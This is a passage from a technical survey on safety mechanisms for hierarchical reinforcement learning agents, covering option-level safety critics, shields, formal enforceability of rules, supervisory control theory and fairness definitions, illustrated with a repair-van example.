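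and the estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards it. Suppose the critic gives the school road a safety of 0.8 from the depot. The van drives one safe step, the option continues, and from the new position the estimate is 0.6. The target is 0.6, and with α = 0.1 the estimate at the depot falls to 0.78. Over many trips, news of late arrivals travels back to the place where the manager makes its decision.

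The critic can be a table for small problems, but Ascari and colleagues use a neural network for larger ones. The theorem guarantees that there is one correct score to learn, but not that a network trained this way will find it. The method does not need a model of traffic, but somebody still has to write the rules into a program that recognises an unsafe step.

### Reweighting, blocking and budgets

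Once each option has a score, Ascari and colleagues multiply the manager's probabilities by the scores and rescale.

On a morning when the van is ready only at 7:47, it would leave the school road at exactly 8:00 in normal traffic, and the school-road option has a safety of 0.5. The ring road has a safety of 0.9, because on one trip in ten the worker takes a shortcut past the school. The manager picks the ring road with probability 0.2 and the school road with probability 0.8. Multiplying each probability by the route's safety gives 0.18 and 0.40, which add up to 0.58. Dividing each product by that sum gives the ring road a new probability of about 0.31 and the school road about 0.69, so the riskier route is still more than twice as likely to be chosen.

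Two other rules would treat the same scores differently. A hard threshold removes every option with a safety score below a set value, here 0.8. A limit on expected cost lets the manager choose freely as long as the average number of violations stays within a budget, here 0.3 per trip if each unsafe trip counts as one violation. A manager that prefers the school road would then take it half the time, the most the budget allows.

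| Rule | Ring road (safety 0.9) | School road (safety 0.5) | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Reweighting | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Expected violations at most 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |

In this example reweighting barely reduces the risk, and it does even less when the manager has a strong preference. If the manager picks the school road with probability 0.99, and that route has a safety score of only 0.05, reweighting still sends the van there about 85% of the time. Only a score of zero rules an option out. Rescaling also hides the case in which every option is bad. With scores of 0.02 and 0.01, the rescaled probabilities still add up to one, even though both options are almost certain to cause a violation. The sum of the reweighted probabilities before rescaling would reveal this, because it equals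 the probability that the manager's unaided choice would be safe. A governor could raise an alarm when that sum is low, although Ascari and colleagues use it only for rescaling.

Reweighting has advantages over a threshold during training. Ascari and colleagues start their table of scores at 0.5 for every option, so a threshold of 0.8 would initially block them all. Reweighting leaves the manager's probabilities unchanged when scores are equal and intervenes gradually as the critic learns. It also varies smoothly with the scores, so standard training methods can adjust the manager's policy through it.

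Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, use a threshold instead. Their simulated car's manager chooses a lane and a target point in it, and a formula rates the risk of the path to that point by its closeness to surrounding vehicles. If the risk reaches the threshold, the governor switches to the lane with the highest expected reward among those whose risk is below the threshold. If no lane qualifies, it picks the least risky one, so the car always has a lane to follow. Jin and colleagues multiply the risk rating by a weight that they increase during training, because a strict check at the start could leave the car with an overcautious policy. Ascari's gradual reweighting addresses the same difficulty, but here the threshold eventually takes full effect.

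Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) point out in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected cost can be met even when the rare bad case is disastrous, for example when an electric car runs out of charge on a motorway. They therefore limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst share α of runs. Suppose one route always puts the van on the closed road for one minute, while another puts it there for ten minutes on one trip in ten and otherwise not at all. Both routes average one minute there. Over the worst 5% of trips, however, the first averages one minute and the second averages ten, so a CVaR limit of five minutes rejects only the second route.

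In Lu and colleagues' system, a worker first learns to travel between nearby points, without trying to keep costs down, and estimates the range of costs for each short trip. A search algorithm at the upper level then combines these trips into the best route whose total cost stays within the limit. Lu and colleagues don't use a learned manager for this because it would have to give the worker a budget for each trip and ensure that the budgets add up, and the worker would have to perform well under any budget it received. With the search, the company could tighten the limit in the morning and plan new routes at once, without the retraining that a manager trained under one fixed limit would need.

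### The LogiCity experiments

Ascari and colleagues tested their shield in LogiCity, the simulated grid of streets where they also tried the penalties and the Lagrangian method. A coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether it is school time for the whole episode. A violation ends the episode without a reward, so even an agent without the shield has some reason to avoid one. Each of the four options takes the agent to the next intersection in one direction.

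The large map measures 43 by 43 cells and has eight pedestrians during school time and a military zone that is always forbidden. The stochastic map measures 23 by 23 cells and has three pedestrians. On this map the agent has inertia, which means that at each step it has a 0.3 probability of repeating its previous move, whatever move it has chosen. An agent that waits until it is next to a pedestrian before turning may therefore fail to turn.

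Ascari and colleagues tested two versions of the shield, one with a critic trained in advance and one with a critic that learned alongside the manager. They compared these with five other agents. Two of the five chose single actions, one with no protection and one with the one-step shield. The other three chose options, one with no protection, one with a penalty in the reward and one with the Lagrangian method. They trained every agent for 500,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

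| Map | Compared with | Fewer violations, pretrained critic | Fewer violations, online critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options without protection | Near-zero total | 87% |
| Large | Options with Lagrangian method | Near-zero total | 83% |
| Stochastic | Options with Lagrangian method | 99% | 80% |
| Stochastic | Options with penalty | 99% | 79% |
| Stochastic | Single actions with one-step shield | 98% | 75% |

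Both versions also learned to reach the goal by a near-optimal route. On the large map, the only other agents to do this consistently were the two in the table. The rest committed few violations but never solved the task. They included both the agent with the one-step shield and the unprotected agent that chose single actions, so the failure probably has more to do with the length of the route than with the shield.

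The comparison is fairer on the stochastic map, since every agent there learned a good policy. The one-step shield reacts when a pedestrian is in the next cell, but by then inertia may carry the agent forward. The critic learns from earlier slips that the street itself is dangerous, so it lowers the score at the previous intersection. The 75% to 98% reduction compared with the older shield is good evidence that looking ahead over a whole option helps when the environment is unreliable.

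Percentages can hide how many violations remain. In tuning runs with three seeds each, the chosen Lagrangian setting committed about 773 violations on the large map and 77 on the stochastic one. If the main runs were similar, the online critic still allowed roughly 130 and 15, respectively, while it learned. Pretraining removes most of these, but if an unprotected manager collects the pretraining data on real streets, the violations simply happen earlier. The extra computation is modest. On a laptop, 100,000 training steps on the stochastic map took 193 seconds with the online neural critic, compared with 109 seconds for the unprotected agent with options.

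The experiments provide less evidence about scores in the middle of the range. Ascari and colleagues assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise, so each step is either safe or unsafe. On the large map, where no inertia disturbs the agent, the true safety of most options should therefore be close to 0 or 1. Reweighting then works almost like a hard block, and the runs hardly test how it handles a choice between options scored 0.9 and 0.5. Ascari and colleagues also judge the critic's accuracy by looking at maps of its scores, which mark the right areas as dangerous. They do not report how often an option with a score of 0.7 ends safely, though a threshold at 0.8 would depend on this.

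School time is also simpler in LogiCity than in the repair company's district, because in LogiCity it never begins during a trip. To judge the van's trips, the critic would need the time of day in its state and enough training on departures shortly before eight.

### Why a new manager can keep the old scores

The definition of option safety contains no term for the manager's policy. Once the van has set off by the ring road, the risk is the same whether that route was the manager's first choice or a last resort. Ascari and colleagues conclude that a critic can learn from trips that any manager ordered. The company could replace the manager and keep the critic's scores, as long as the new manager uses the same options. However, the manager does affect which options the critic observes, so the score of a route that no manager ever chose rests on little or no evidence.

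The worker's policy, by contrast, affects the expected value. If the company retrains the worker to drive faster, and the worker starts taking the shortcut past the school on half of its trips, the true safety of the ring road option falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The stored score stays at 0.9 until the critic has trained on enough new trips. A change in traffic or in the rule for when the option ends has the same effect.

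Ascari and colleagues assume that the options are given, and name this as their main limitation. In LogiCity, each option is a fixed routine that walks in a straight line to the next intersection, so the worker's behavior never changes. In many hierarchical agents, however, the worker is a learned policy that may still be changing while the critic scores it. The experiments provide no evidence about that case.

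### Protection below the manager

*HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) starts with the gap between what the manager chooses and what the worker does. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to reach its charger without hitting walls or cats. A planner draws a safe path as a series of subgoals, and a learned controller steers towards each in turn. Training rewards the controller only for getting closer to the subgoal, so it may cut a corner where a cat is lying.

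They address this by measuring how reliably the controller stays near the path. They train a neural network to act as a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every position around a subgoal. The number is zero at the subgoal and positive elsewhere, and it should fall with each step the controller takes. The positions whose numbers are below a certain threshold form a region in which the robot should stay while it heads for that subgoal. The regions of neighbouring subgoals overlap. If the robot leaves one region without entering the next, the shield sends it back to the previous subgoal. The planner also uses the regions to discard any subgoal whose region contains an obstacle. Its plans therefore take into account how the robot's actual controller behaves, much as an option's score reflects the actual worker.

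Across five trained networks, the required properties failed on at most 0.3% of test steps. Xiong and colleagues then attacked the system in a simulation in which the robot would hit a cat if it strayed more than 30 centimetres from its path. When they added noise of up to 4 centimetres to the controller's input, the robot stayed within 15 centimetres. When they also attacked the learned Lyapunov function, the first violation came with noise of 4 centimetres on 60% of the steps. The shield was therefore fairly robust, but clearly weaker when its own learned component was attacked. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the learned function gives no verifiable guarantee. Their obstacles also did not move. *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, a later paper by Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, trains the function and the controller together.

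Another way to close the gap is to give the manager only workers designed to act safely. In *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a learned manager coordinates a set of low-level controllers that use optimisation or sampling to plan safe movements. The safety claim depends on these controllers, so the manager can learn which one suits the traffic. This works for avoiding collisions, because a controller can assess that risk from nearby vehicles, but it doesn't work for a rule like the van's fairness limit.

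Jin and colleagues put safeguards on both the manager and the worker that control their car. They argue that checking the manager's path is not enough, because the worker's actions or a change in traffic can raise the risk after the path is approved. The worker acts every tenth of a second, while the manager normally chooses once a second. If the risk reaches the threshold between the manager's choices, the governor moves the worker's steering and acceleration towards those of a cautious standard driving model. It can also end the manager's current choice early and make it choose again.

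Adding both checks cut the collision rate from 0.07% to 0.03% in simulated traffic and from 0.05% to 0.02% in traffic from recorded motorway data. The average speed in simulation fell only slightly, from 12.7 to 12.6 metres per second. A flat policy without any of these checks had an even lower collision rate in simulation, 0.01%, but it drove at only 8.9 metres per second and seldom changed lanes. The tests comprised 100 episodes, too few to measure a rate per episode as low as 0.03%, so the percentages presumably count time steps. Jin and colleagues tested both checks together against neither, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the check at the manager's level.

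*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) makes a stronger claim for protection at the lower level. A learned policy proposes either to do nothing or to disconnect one power line. A safety shield then simulates the grid one step ahead and vetoes the proposal if it would overload any line. Malik describes this as a safety guarantee that holds however good or bad the policy is.

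On a small grid, Malik removed a line from service and counted how many of 200 time steps the grid survived. The flat policy lasted 50 steps on average. Adding a shield raised this to 158, with about 24 vetoes per episode. The hierarchical policy with a shield survived all 200 steps and was vetoed only once in four episodes. Malik concludes that neither hierarchy nor shielding is enough alone. The results from a larger grid do not support this, because all four variants survived all 200 steps there. The heaviest load on any line averaged 87% of its limit with the shielded hierarchical policy and 88% with the unshielded flat policy. The paper's numbers may be unreliable, because it gives two different limits for the shield (100% and 98% of a line's capacity) and still contains drafting notes.

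The results on the small grid also contradict the guarantee. The shield was meant to prevent any load above 100% of the limit, but under the shielded flat policy the heaviest load averaged 114%. This is probably because even doing nothing can overload the grid after a line has failed. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this problem because they plan more than one step ahead.

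## Which properties can be enforced from the manager's level

Once every available action could overload Malik's grid, a better forecast of the next step would probably not have prevented an overload. Whether a governor can enforce a rule depends on the form of the rule and on which events the governor can prevent and observe. Researchers in computer security and control engineering worked this out for programs and machines, and much of their theory also applies to a manager and its options.

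### Safety, liveness and rules about many runs

A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can put things right. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give the condition in symbols. Slightly simplified, it is

¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃σ′ ≤ σ : ∀τ ≥ σ′ : ¬P(τ),

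where P(σ) means that the trace σ obeys the rule, σ′ is a finite beginning of σ, and τ is any trace that starts with σ′. The van's school rule has this form. Once the record places the van on the school road at 8:05, nothing it does later can make the trace acceptable.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. "The van eventually repairs every reported fault" is an example. However long a southern customer has waited, the van may still come tomorrow, so no finite record proves a violation. A deadline turns this into a safety property. If the van must arrive within 24 hours, a record of 24 hours without its arrival proves a violation.

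Safety and liveness properties both apply to one trace at a time. Other rules apply to the whole set of traces that a system can produce, and Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call these hyperproperties. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set that contains the trace set of each system that complies. In their example, a one-second limit on the mean response time within each run is a rule for single traces, but the same limit on the mean over all runs is a hyperproperty, because fast runs can make up for a slow one. The van's fairness rule is a property of single traces if it applies to each week's record, but a hyperproperty if it applies to the average gap over all the weeks that might occur. This is one reason fairness rates are a special case.

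A governor that blocks options removes some of the agent's possible traces. If all the traces obeyed a safety or liveness property before, the remaining ones still do. But a hyperproperty can break. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing the first two choices makes the program always output the secret.

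Suppose the repair company varies its van's route so that thieves cannot tell when the van carries copper pipe. If a governor keeps heavy loads, including the copper, off an old bridge, anyone who sees the van on the bridge can tell it has no copper inside, even though every trip obeys the weight limit. Checking whether routes reveal the cargo requires comparing the records of several trips. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys logics for stating requirements like this and algorithms for monitoring them.

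### What a governor can enforce by refusing

Nine years before the paper on hyperproperties, Schneider asked in *Enforceable Security Policies* which rules a monitor can enforce if its only power is to stop a program. The monitor checks each step just before the program takes it and stops the program if the step would break the rule. It has no information about future steps or other runs.

A monitor that can only halt a program is restricted in three ways. It has to judge each run separately. It has to stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps would have corrected it, because the program might end before reaching them. And it has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Together these restrictions are equivalent to the definition of a safety property, so the monitor cannot enforce any other kind of property.

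In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has received payment. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing. The van's governor has the same limitation. It can refuse every job until the manager picks the southern one, but if the manager is free to leave the van in the depot, the southern customer may never be served.

The steps in Schneider's analysis can be as small as a memory access or as large as a high-level operation, so the result also covers a manager-level check, whose traces consist of options and the states between them.

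Schneider also shows that several monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their rules. This suits a program, which can always stop, but a van that has to meet a service target cannot. With the ring road closed on that Thursday morning, a governor for the school rule would have permitted only the boiler, and a governor for the fairness rule only the school road, so using both would have left the manager no permitted choice.

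Not every safety property is enforceable, because a monitor cannot stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turn this observation into an exact condition. They divide events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and others that it can only observe, such as the passage of time. Two of their examples look alike:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units.
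- After a request, a delivery must follow within three time units.

The monitor can enforce the login rule by refusing any login that comes too early. It cannot enforce the delivery rule, because if no delivery has happened when the time runs out, the next event is a tick of the clock, which the monitor cannot refuse.

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. First, every trace that violates the rule must have a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant, and that beginning must not end in an event the monitor can only observe. Second, a computer must be able to decide which finite traces can still be continued so that they obey the rule. Third, the empty trace must obey the rule. If a rule is given as a finite-state automaton, a program can check whether it is enforceable and, if so, construct the monitor. No general procedure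 exists for rules given as pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack as memory.

By this standard, the school rule is not enforceable as it stands. If a lorry holds the van up there, the violation occurs at 8:00, but at the turn the trip could still have gone well. A governor can enforce a stricter rule, such as the 7:47 limit on entering that allows for a ten-minute delay. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original one too but also blocks acceptable runs, and in the extreme case the stricter rule permits nothing.

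A manager-level check has to apply the stricter rule even earlier, because its margin has to cover every delay between the depot and the far end of the road.

### Governors that hold back or add actions

Ligatti and colleagues study monitors that can do more than halt a program. An edit automaton can suppress an action that the program attempts and insert actions of its own. The resulting run must always obey the rule, and the automaton must not change a run that already obeys it.

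A monitor that can withhold actions and release them later can enforce some rules that a monitor limited to halting the program cannot. Suppose the rule is that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. The monitor intercepts each action and lets the program continue as though the action had happened. If the program performs the audit, the monitor releases everything it has held back, so the run visible from outside is either empty or includes an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program could not enforce this rule, because it is a liveness property.

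This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. In effect, a valid run always reaches another point where everything so far is in order and the monitor can release it. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties. "Every opened file is eventually closed" is not one if the program uses several files, because the program might always open the next file before it closes the last one, so the files are never all closed.

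This kind of pretence does not work for some actions. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply determines what the program does next. The monitor cannot hold the email back and still get the reply. Actions whose effect depends on timing cause a similar problem.

As with the email, a governor cannot hold back a repair, let the manager proceed as if the van had mended the boiler, and send the van later once the rest of the day has turned out to be fair. It can hold back a plan, though. If the manager drafts the whole day's schedule before the van leaves, the governor can withhold the draft until it contains a southern job. The governor could also insert the southern job itself, but it would then be choosing jobs as well as refusing them, and it would acquire the weakness that Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated, where a small change in the code turns help into harm.

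### Supervisors and controllable events

In control engineering, supervisory control theory, which goes back to Ramadge and Wonham, deals with systems that change through separate events, such as a machine starting, finishing or breaking down. A supervisor watches the events and can disable only the controllable ones. Unlike Schneider's monitor, it should also be nonblocking, which means that the system can always go on to complete a task.

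Let L be the set of all event sequences that the system can produce, M the set of those that complete a task, and U the set of uncontrollable events. The specification K is the set of completed sequences that the designer wants to permit, and K̄ is the set of all their beginnings. K is controllable if

K̄U ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

If a permitted sequence is under way and an uncontrollable event can happen next, the sequence extended by that event must also be permitted. Suppose "enter the school road" is controllable and "the clock strikes eight" is not. A specification that permits entry at 7:59 but forbids being on the road at eight fails this test, because the clock can strike before the van leaves.

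If a specification is not controllable, the designer can instead enforce the largest part of it that is. This part exists because the union of any two controllable specifications is also controllable. The resulting supervisor is maximally permissive, meaning it disables no more than necessary.

Zhong and Wonham extended the theory to two levels. *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2022) explains that the designer chooses a smaller set H of high-level events and deletes all other events from the detailed sequences to obtain an abstract model. This deletion is a function Q, so the abstract model can produce the sequences in Q(L). The designer then builds a supervisor for the abstract model. Hierarchical consistency requires that this supervisor also works on the detailed system, without blocking it or forbidding more than necessary.

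An abstract model can misrepresent the detailed system by showing as possible something the system cannot do, or by leaving out a means of prevention that the system has.

**The observer property** rules out the first failure. It requires that whenever *s* is the beginning of a completed detailed sequence and Q(s) is the beginning of a completed abstract sequence *t*, there is a continuation *w* such that

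sw ∈ M and Q(sw) = t.

The observer property requires any completion in the abstract model to remain available in the detailed system, whatever hidden events have already happened. Suppose a repair van has two possible runs, "depart, pump works, repair" and "depart, pump fails, return". An abstract model that leaves out the pump contains "depart, repair" and "depart, return". After "depart, pump fails", the detailed system can no longer produce "depart, repair", so the observer property fails. If every trip must end in a repair, a supervisor designed on the abstract model will disable "return", leaving a van with a failed pump stuck at the customer's door.

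**Output control consistency**, Zhong and Wonham's own condition, deals with hidden means of prevention. For an abstraction that deletes events, it requires that

if swe ∈ L, w ∈ (Σ∖H)* and e ∈ H ∩ U, then w ∈ U*,

where Σ is the set of all events and an asterisk stands for any finite sequence of events from the set. In words, if a high-level event counts as uncontrollable, all the hidden events that lead up to it must be uncontrollable too. Suppose the abstract model contains "depart" and the uncontrollable event "a camera records a fine", but leaves out the controllable turn into the school road in between. In the abstract model, a fine can follow any departure and nobody can prevent it, so a supervisor that must rule out fines keeps the van in the depot. On the detailed system, it would be enough to disable the turn.

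Komenda and Masopust (2019), in *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, describe a weaker condition that also suffices, called local control consistency. It requires only that whenever some hidden sequence leads to the uncontrollable event, a hidden sequence of uncontrollable events also leads to it. Suppose the police can divert the van onto the school road at any time. The turn is still controllable, so output control consistency still fails. The weaker condition holds because a fine is now possible whatever the supervisor does, so the abstract model is now accurate about what can be prevented.

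A specification is controllable on the abstract model exactly when its detailed counterpart is controllable on the detailed system, provided that the abstraction meets the observer property and local control consistency and that every event is observable. Komenda and Masopust note that these conditions depend only on the system and the choice of high-level events, so the company could change its rules without testing the abstraction again.

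The supervisor in this theory acts on the detailed system, where it can disable any controllable event as it comes due, such as the turn into the school road when the van reaches the junction. A manager-level check has no access to the junction, so it needs its own condition.

### The largest set of safe states

For a manager-level check, the start of an option is the only controllable event. Everything the worker and the environment do until the option ends is uncontrollable. No hidden event is controllable, so output control consistency holds automatically, but the governor has to find a safe choice with far less control over what happens.

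Assume that the worker's policies are fixed, and that the state includes everything the rules refer to, such as the time and the week's service record. Let B be the set of states that break a rule. For an option *o* that starts in state *s*, let Path(s, o) contain every state through which some execution of the option can pass, and End(s, o) every state in which it can end. For any set X of states in which the manager makes decisions, define

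F(X) = { s ∈ X : some option o has Path(s, o) ∩ B = ∅ and End(s, o) ⊆ X }.

The procedure starts with all decision states outside B and applies F repeatedly. Each round removes the states in which every option might break a rule or end in a state that an earlier round removed. If there are finitely many states, the process stops at a set W from which F removes no more states. The governor permits an option only if none of its executions breaks a rule and all of them end in W.

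This check keeps the agent safe as long as it starts in W, because every permitted option ends in a state that again offers a permitted option. No other manager-level check could guarantee safety from a state outside W. Every option in a state removed in the first round can lead to a violation. Every option in a state removed later can lead either to a violation or to a state removed earlier, from which a violation is still possible by the same argument. W is also the largest set with this property because combining two safe sets gives another safe set, which is also why a largest controllable specification exists.

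The method is close to the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve for single actions, except that the opponent's moves now include the worker's conduct, which makes the safe set smaller. In an earlier example, the worker took a shortcut past the school on one ring-road trip in ten. A single bad execution is enough to disqualify the ring-road option, while a shield at the junction could have forbidden only the turn onto the shortcut.

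Now suppose the van is at the depot at ten in the morning, with one job in the east and one in the north. The roads to both customers are open. Because of a one-way system, the van can leave the eastern customer only towards the north, and the only road back from the north runs past the school. The van may not stay in either customer's street after the repair.

| Decision state | Option | Breaks a rule on the way? | Ends in |
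|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Wait | No | Depot |
| Depot | Northern job | No | North |
| Depot | Eastern job | No | East |
| East | Northern job | No | North |
| East | Stay in the street | Yes | East |
| North | Return past the school | Yes | Depot |
| North | Stay in the street | Yes | North |

A governor that checks one option at a time approves the northern job. The trip out and the repair break no rule, and the job's option safety, as Ascari and colleagues define it, would be 1. After the repair, the governor has to refuse both remaining options, and the van breaks the parking rule while it waits.

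Looking two options ahead doesn't solve the problem. The governor would reject the northern job but approve the eastern one, because the northern job can safely follow it. It would detect the dead end only once the van was in the east. For any fixed number of steps, a long enough chain of one-way streets would cause the same failure.

Calculating W removes North in the first round and East in the second. The depot stays because the van can always wait there, so the governor keeps the van in the depot at 10:00. If each job takes 60 to 90 minutes, including the trip out, a van that leaves for the north at 14:00 cannot finish before the school road opens at 15:00, so the governor can permit the northern job from 14:00. By the same reasoning, it can permit the eastern job from 13:00, with the northern one to follow.

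Computing W requires knowing every state in which an option can end. Training data may not include an ending that occurs once in ten thousand trips. The calculation also assumes that the governor always knows which state the van is in.

### When different trips produce the same report

Suppose the worker reports "pipe mended" at the end of a job, whichever route it took. A trip by the ring road and a trip past the school then leave the same record at the manager's level. Only the second breaks the school rule, but a check that uses only this record cannot distinguish the two trips. The governor can still refuse any option that might lead past the school, if someone has specified which options those are.

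Supervisory control theory treats this as a problem of partial observation. A specification is observable if it never requires different decisions after two permitted sequences that look the same to the supervisor. Formally, let P be the function that deletes unobservable events. If *s* and *s′* are permitted sequences with P(s) = P(s′), and a controllable event *e* is possible after both, then *e* must be permitted after both or after neither.

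Suppose the van must not cross the old bridge with a trailer, and the supervisor cannot observe whether the worker has attached one. A supervisor that controls both events could forbid either the trailer or the bridge, and either rule would work alone. To permit both events but not their combination, it would have to know whether the trailer was attached. Two observable specifications can thus combine into one that is not observable. Komenda and Masopust (2023) explain in *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* that, for this reason, there may be no largest observable specification to enforce instead.

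Engineers often use a stricter requirement called normality, for which a largest solution does exist. A specification K is normal if

K̄ = P⁻¹[P(K̄)] ∩ L,

which means that any possible sequence that looks like a permitted one is itself permitted. Forbidding the bridge satisfies this. Forbidding the trailer does not, because a run with a trailer would look just like a permitted run without one.

The two requirements coincide if the supervisor can observe every controllable event. A manager-level check meets this condition because it can control only the start of an option and always knows which option it has approved. It therefore has a single most permissive solution. The worker decides whether to use the trailer, so the check cannot forbid that and has to forbid the bridge.

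In general, the governor has to keep track of all the states that fit the reports so far, and it can approve an option only if that option is safe from all of them. Suppose the worker reports "finished" whether it has parked at the east or the west end of a street. Only the ring road is legal from the east end, and only the bridge is legal from the west end. Both parking places belong to W, because each has a safe option. But no single option is safe from both, so a governor that receives only "finished" cannot approve either. The worker could solve this by reporting which end it is at.

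Memory can also help a planner choose safely. In an example from *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), a robot crosses a building room by room, and one room has several doors and a dangerous spot. Which exit is safe depends on the door the robot came in by, so the planner needs to remember the previous room to always choose correctly. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, with their fixed room policies, knowing the current and previous rooms is enough for an optimal planner.

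When observation is partial, a two-level design needs further conditions to connect the levels. One of them, observation consistency, requires that any two abstract sequences that look the same have detailed counterparts that also look the same. Komenda and Masopust show that testing this condition is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method is very unlikely, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can settle every case even for finite automata. They recommend simpler designs that guarantee the condition, such as making every high-level event observable. In the repair company, if the manager's rules mention the school road, the worker would then have to report each use of it as a separate event. The governor could use these reports to detect a violation and stop relying on that option, but they would arrive too late to prevent the first violation.

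### From guarantees for workers to a guarantee for the whole agent

The set W requires certainty, so it is empty if the worker has even a tiny chance of a violation on every trip and waiting isn't safe either. To get a useful guarantee in such cases, a designer has to combine probabilities.

Delgrange and colleagues do this with learned workers. For each room and each exit, they train a policy that leaves by that exit while avoiding bad states. They then compute a planner that chooses the exits. This requires estimating how likely each policy is to succeed, but nobody knows the exact probabilities in the rooms. Training therefore produces a small model of each room along with the policy, and they measure how wrong the model can be.

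Their measure, the transition loss, compares the model's probabilities for the next state with those in the simulator. If the model gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the true values are 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. The loss *l* is the average distance over the steps that the policy takes. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, averaged over the same states, the policy's true value differs from the model's prediction by at most

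γl / (1 − γ).

The value here is the probability of a safe exit, discounted by a factor γ for each step the exit takes. A slow exit therefore counts for less than a fast one, and the value never exceeds the actual probability of a safe exit, so it is a cautious score for a governor to use.

With γ = 0.99 and a loss of 0.001, the bound is about 0.1. The loss must be estimated from simulated steps, which adds a margin of error. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about six million steps, which is practical in a simulator but not on real streets.

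The bound for the policy's starting states is much weaker because it also grows with average episode length. At 50 steps per episode, the same loss of 0.001 gives a bound of 5, which is useless for a value between 0 and 1. The loss would have to fall to 0.00001 for the bound to be 0.05. These bounds also require that the model never classifies a bad state as harmless.

The planner scores a whole route by multiplying the values of the policies along it. Three rooms with a value of 0.95 each give about 0.86. The product is correct only if each value reflects the states in which the robot actually enters the room, which depend on the previous policy and the planner's choices. A policy that is reliable from the middle of a doorway may be poor from its edge. Delgrange and colleagues estimate the entrance states under a planner that chooses at random, so that they can reuse the rooms' guarantees.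 They also bound the error for the whole hierarchical task in terms of the average model error.

In tests on a grid with moving obstacles, a standard deep reinforcement learning method could not learn to cross the whole grid, even with extra rewards to guide it. The hierarchical controller reached the target with high probability, and its measured success was close to the model's prediction. Its low-level policies could also be reused in larger environments built from the same kinds of room.

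A governor can combine probabilities in a similar way to avoid the trap in the north. Let Vₙ(s) be the best achievable probability that the next *n* options break no rule, with V₀(s) = 1 for every state. Then

Vₙ(s) = max over o of E[ safe × Vₙ₋₁(s′) ],

where "safe" is 1 if the option runs to its end without a violation and 0 otherwise, and *s′* is the state in which it ends. In the north, every option breaks a rule, so V₁ is 0 there. The northern job therefore scores 0 from the depot once the governor looks two options ahead, although the job itself is perfectly safe. With *n* set to the number of decisions in a working day, the governor covers the whole day.

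Small risks accumulate over jobs, as they do over the steps of an option. If each job has an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, an agent that does eight jobs a day has only about a 13.5% chance of completing a 250-day working year without a violation.

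## Fairness as something a governor can check

On the Thursday of the burst pipe, a trip to the northern boiler would have broken the fairness rule only because of the 70 faults that came before it. The same trip would have been acceptable in a week with better figures for the south. A rule about a road forbids a specific action, but most fairness rules compare rates across a series of decisions. A governor enforcing such a rule has to keep counts, allow for cases that have not arrived yet, and sometimes change a decision that looks harmless by itself.

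### What the definitions compare

Two common definitions compare groups. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group. Equal opportunity requires the same rate among the people who qualify. For a bank, the first compares the share of all applicants who get a loan, and the second looks only at applicants who would repay it. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a general form that covers both, called conditional parity:

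Pr[x | a, z] = Pr[x | a′, z],

where *x* is the decision, *a* and *a′* are two groups, and *z* is the qualification. Without *z*, the formula is demographic parity. In practice, a designer permits some gap between the two sides.

The repair company's rule is demographic parity, with a visit within 24 hours as the favourable decision. An equal-opportunity version would count only faults that were truly urgent. This version is harder to check, because the company may not know whether a fault was urgent until the van gets there. If no van goes, the company may never find out. Banks have the same difficulty with the applicants they turn away.

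Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. It requires

|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v),

where p_u is the probability that person *u* receives the favourable decision and *D* measures, from 0 to 1, how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task. Two customers with identical faults have a distance of 0, so they must have the same chance of a visit. Somebody has to supply *D* for every pair of people. The record of visits doesn't contain the probabilities either. If one of the two customers got a visit and the other did not, each may still have had a chance of one half. Dwork and Ilvento point out that group definitions are attractive in practice because people can measure them without such a distance.

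### A fair rule can produce an unfair week

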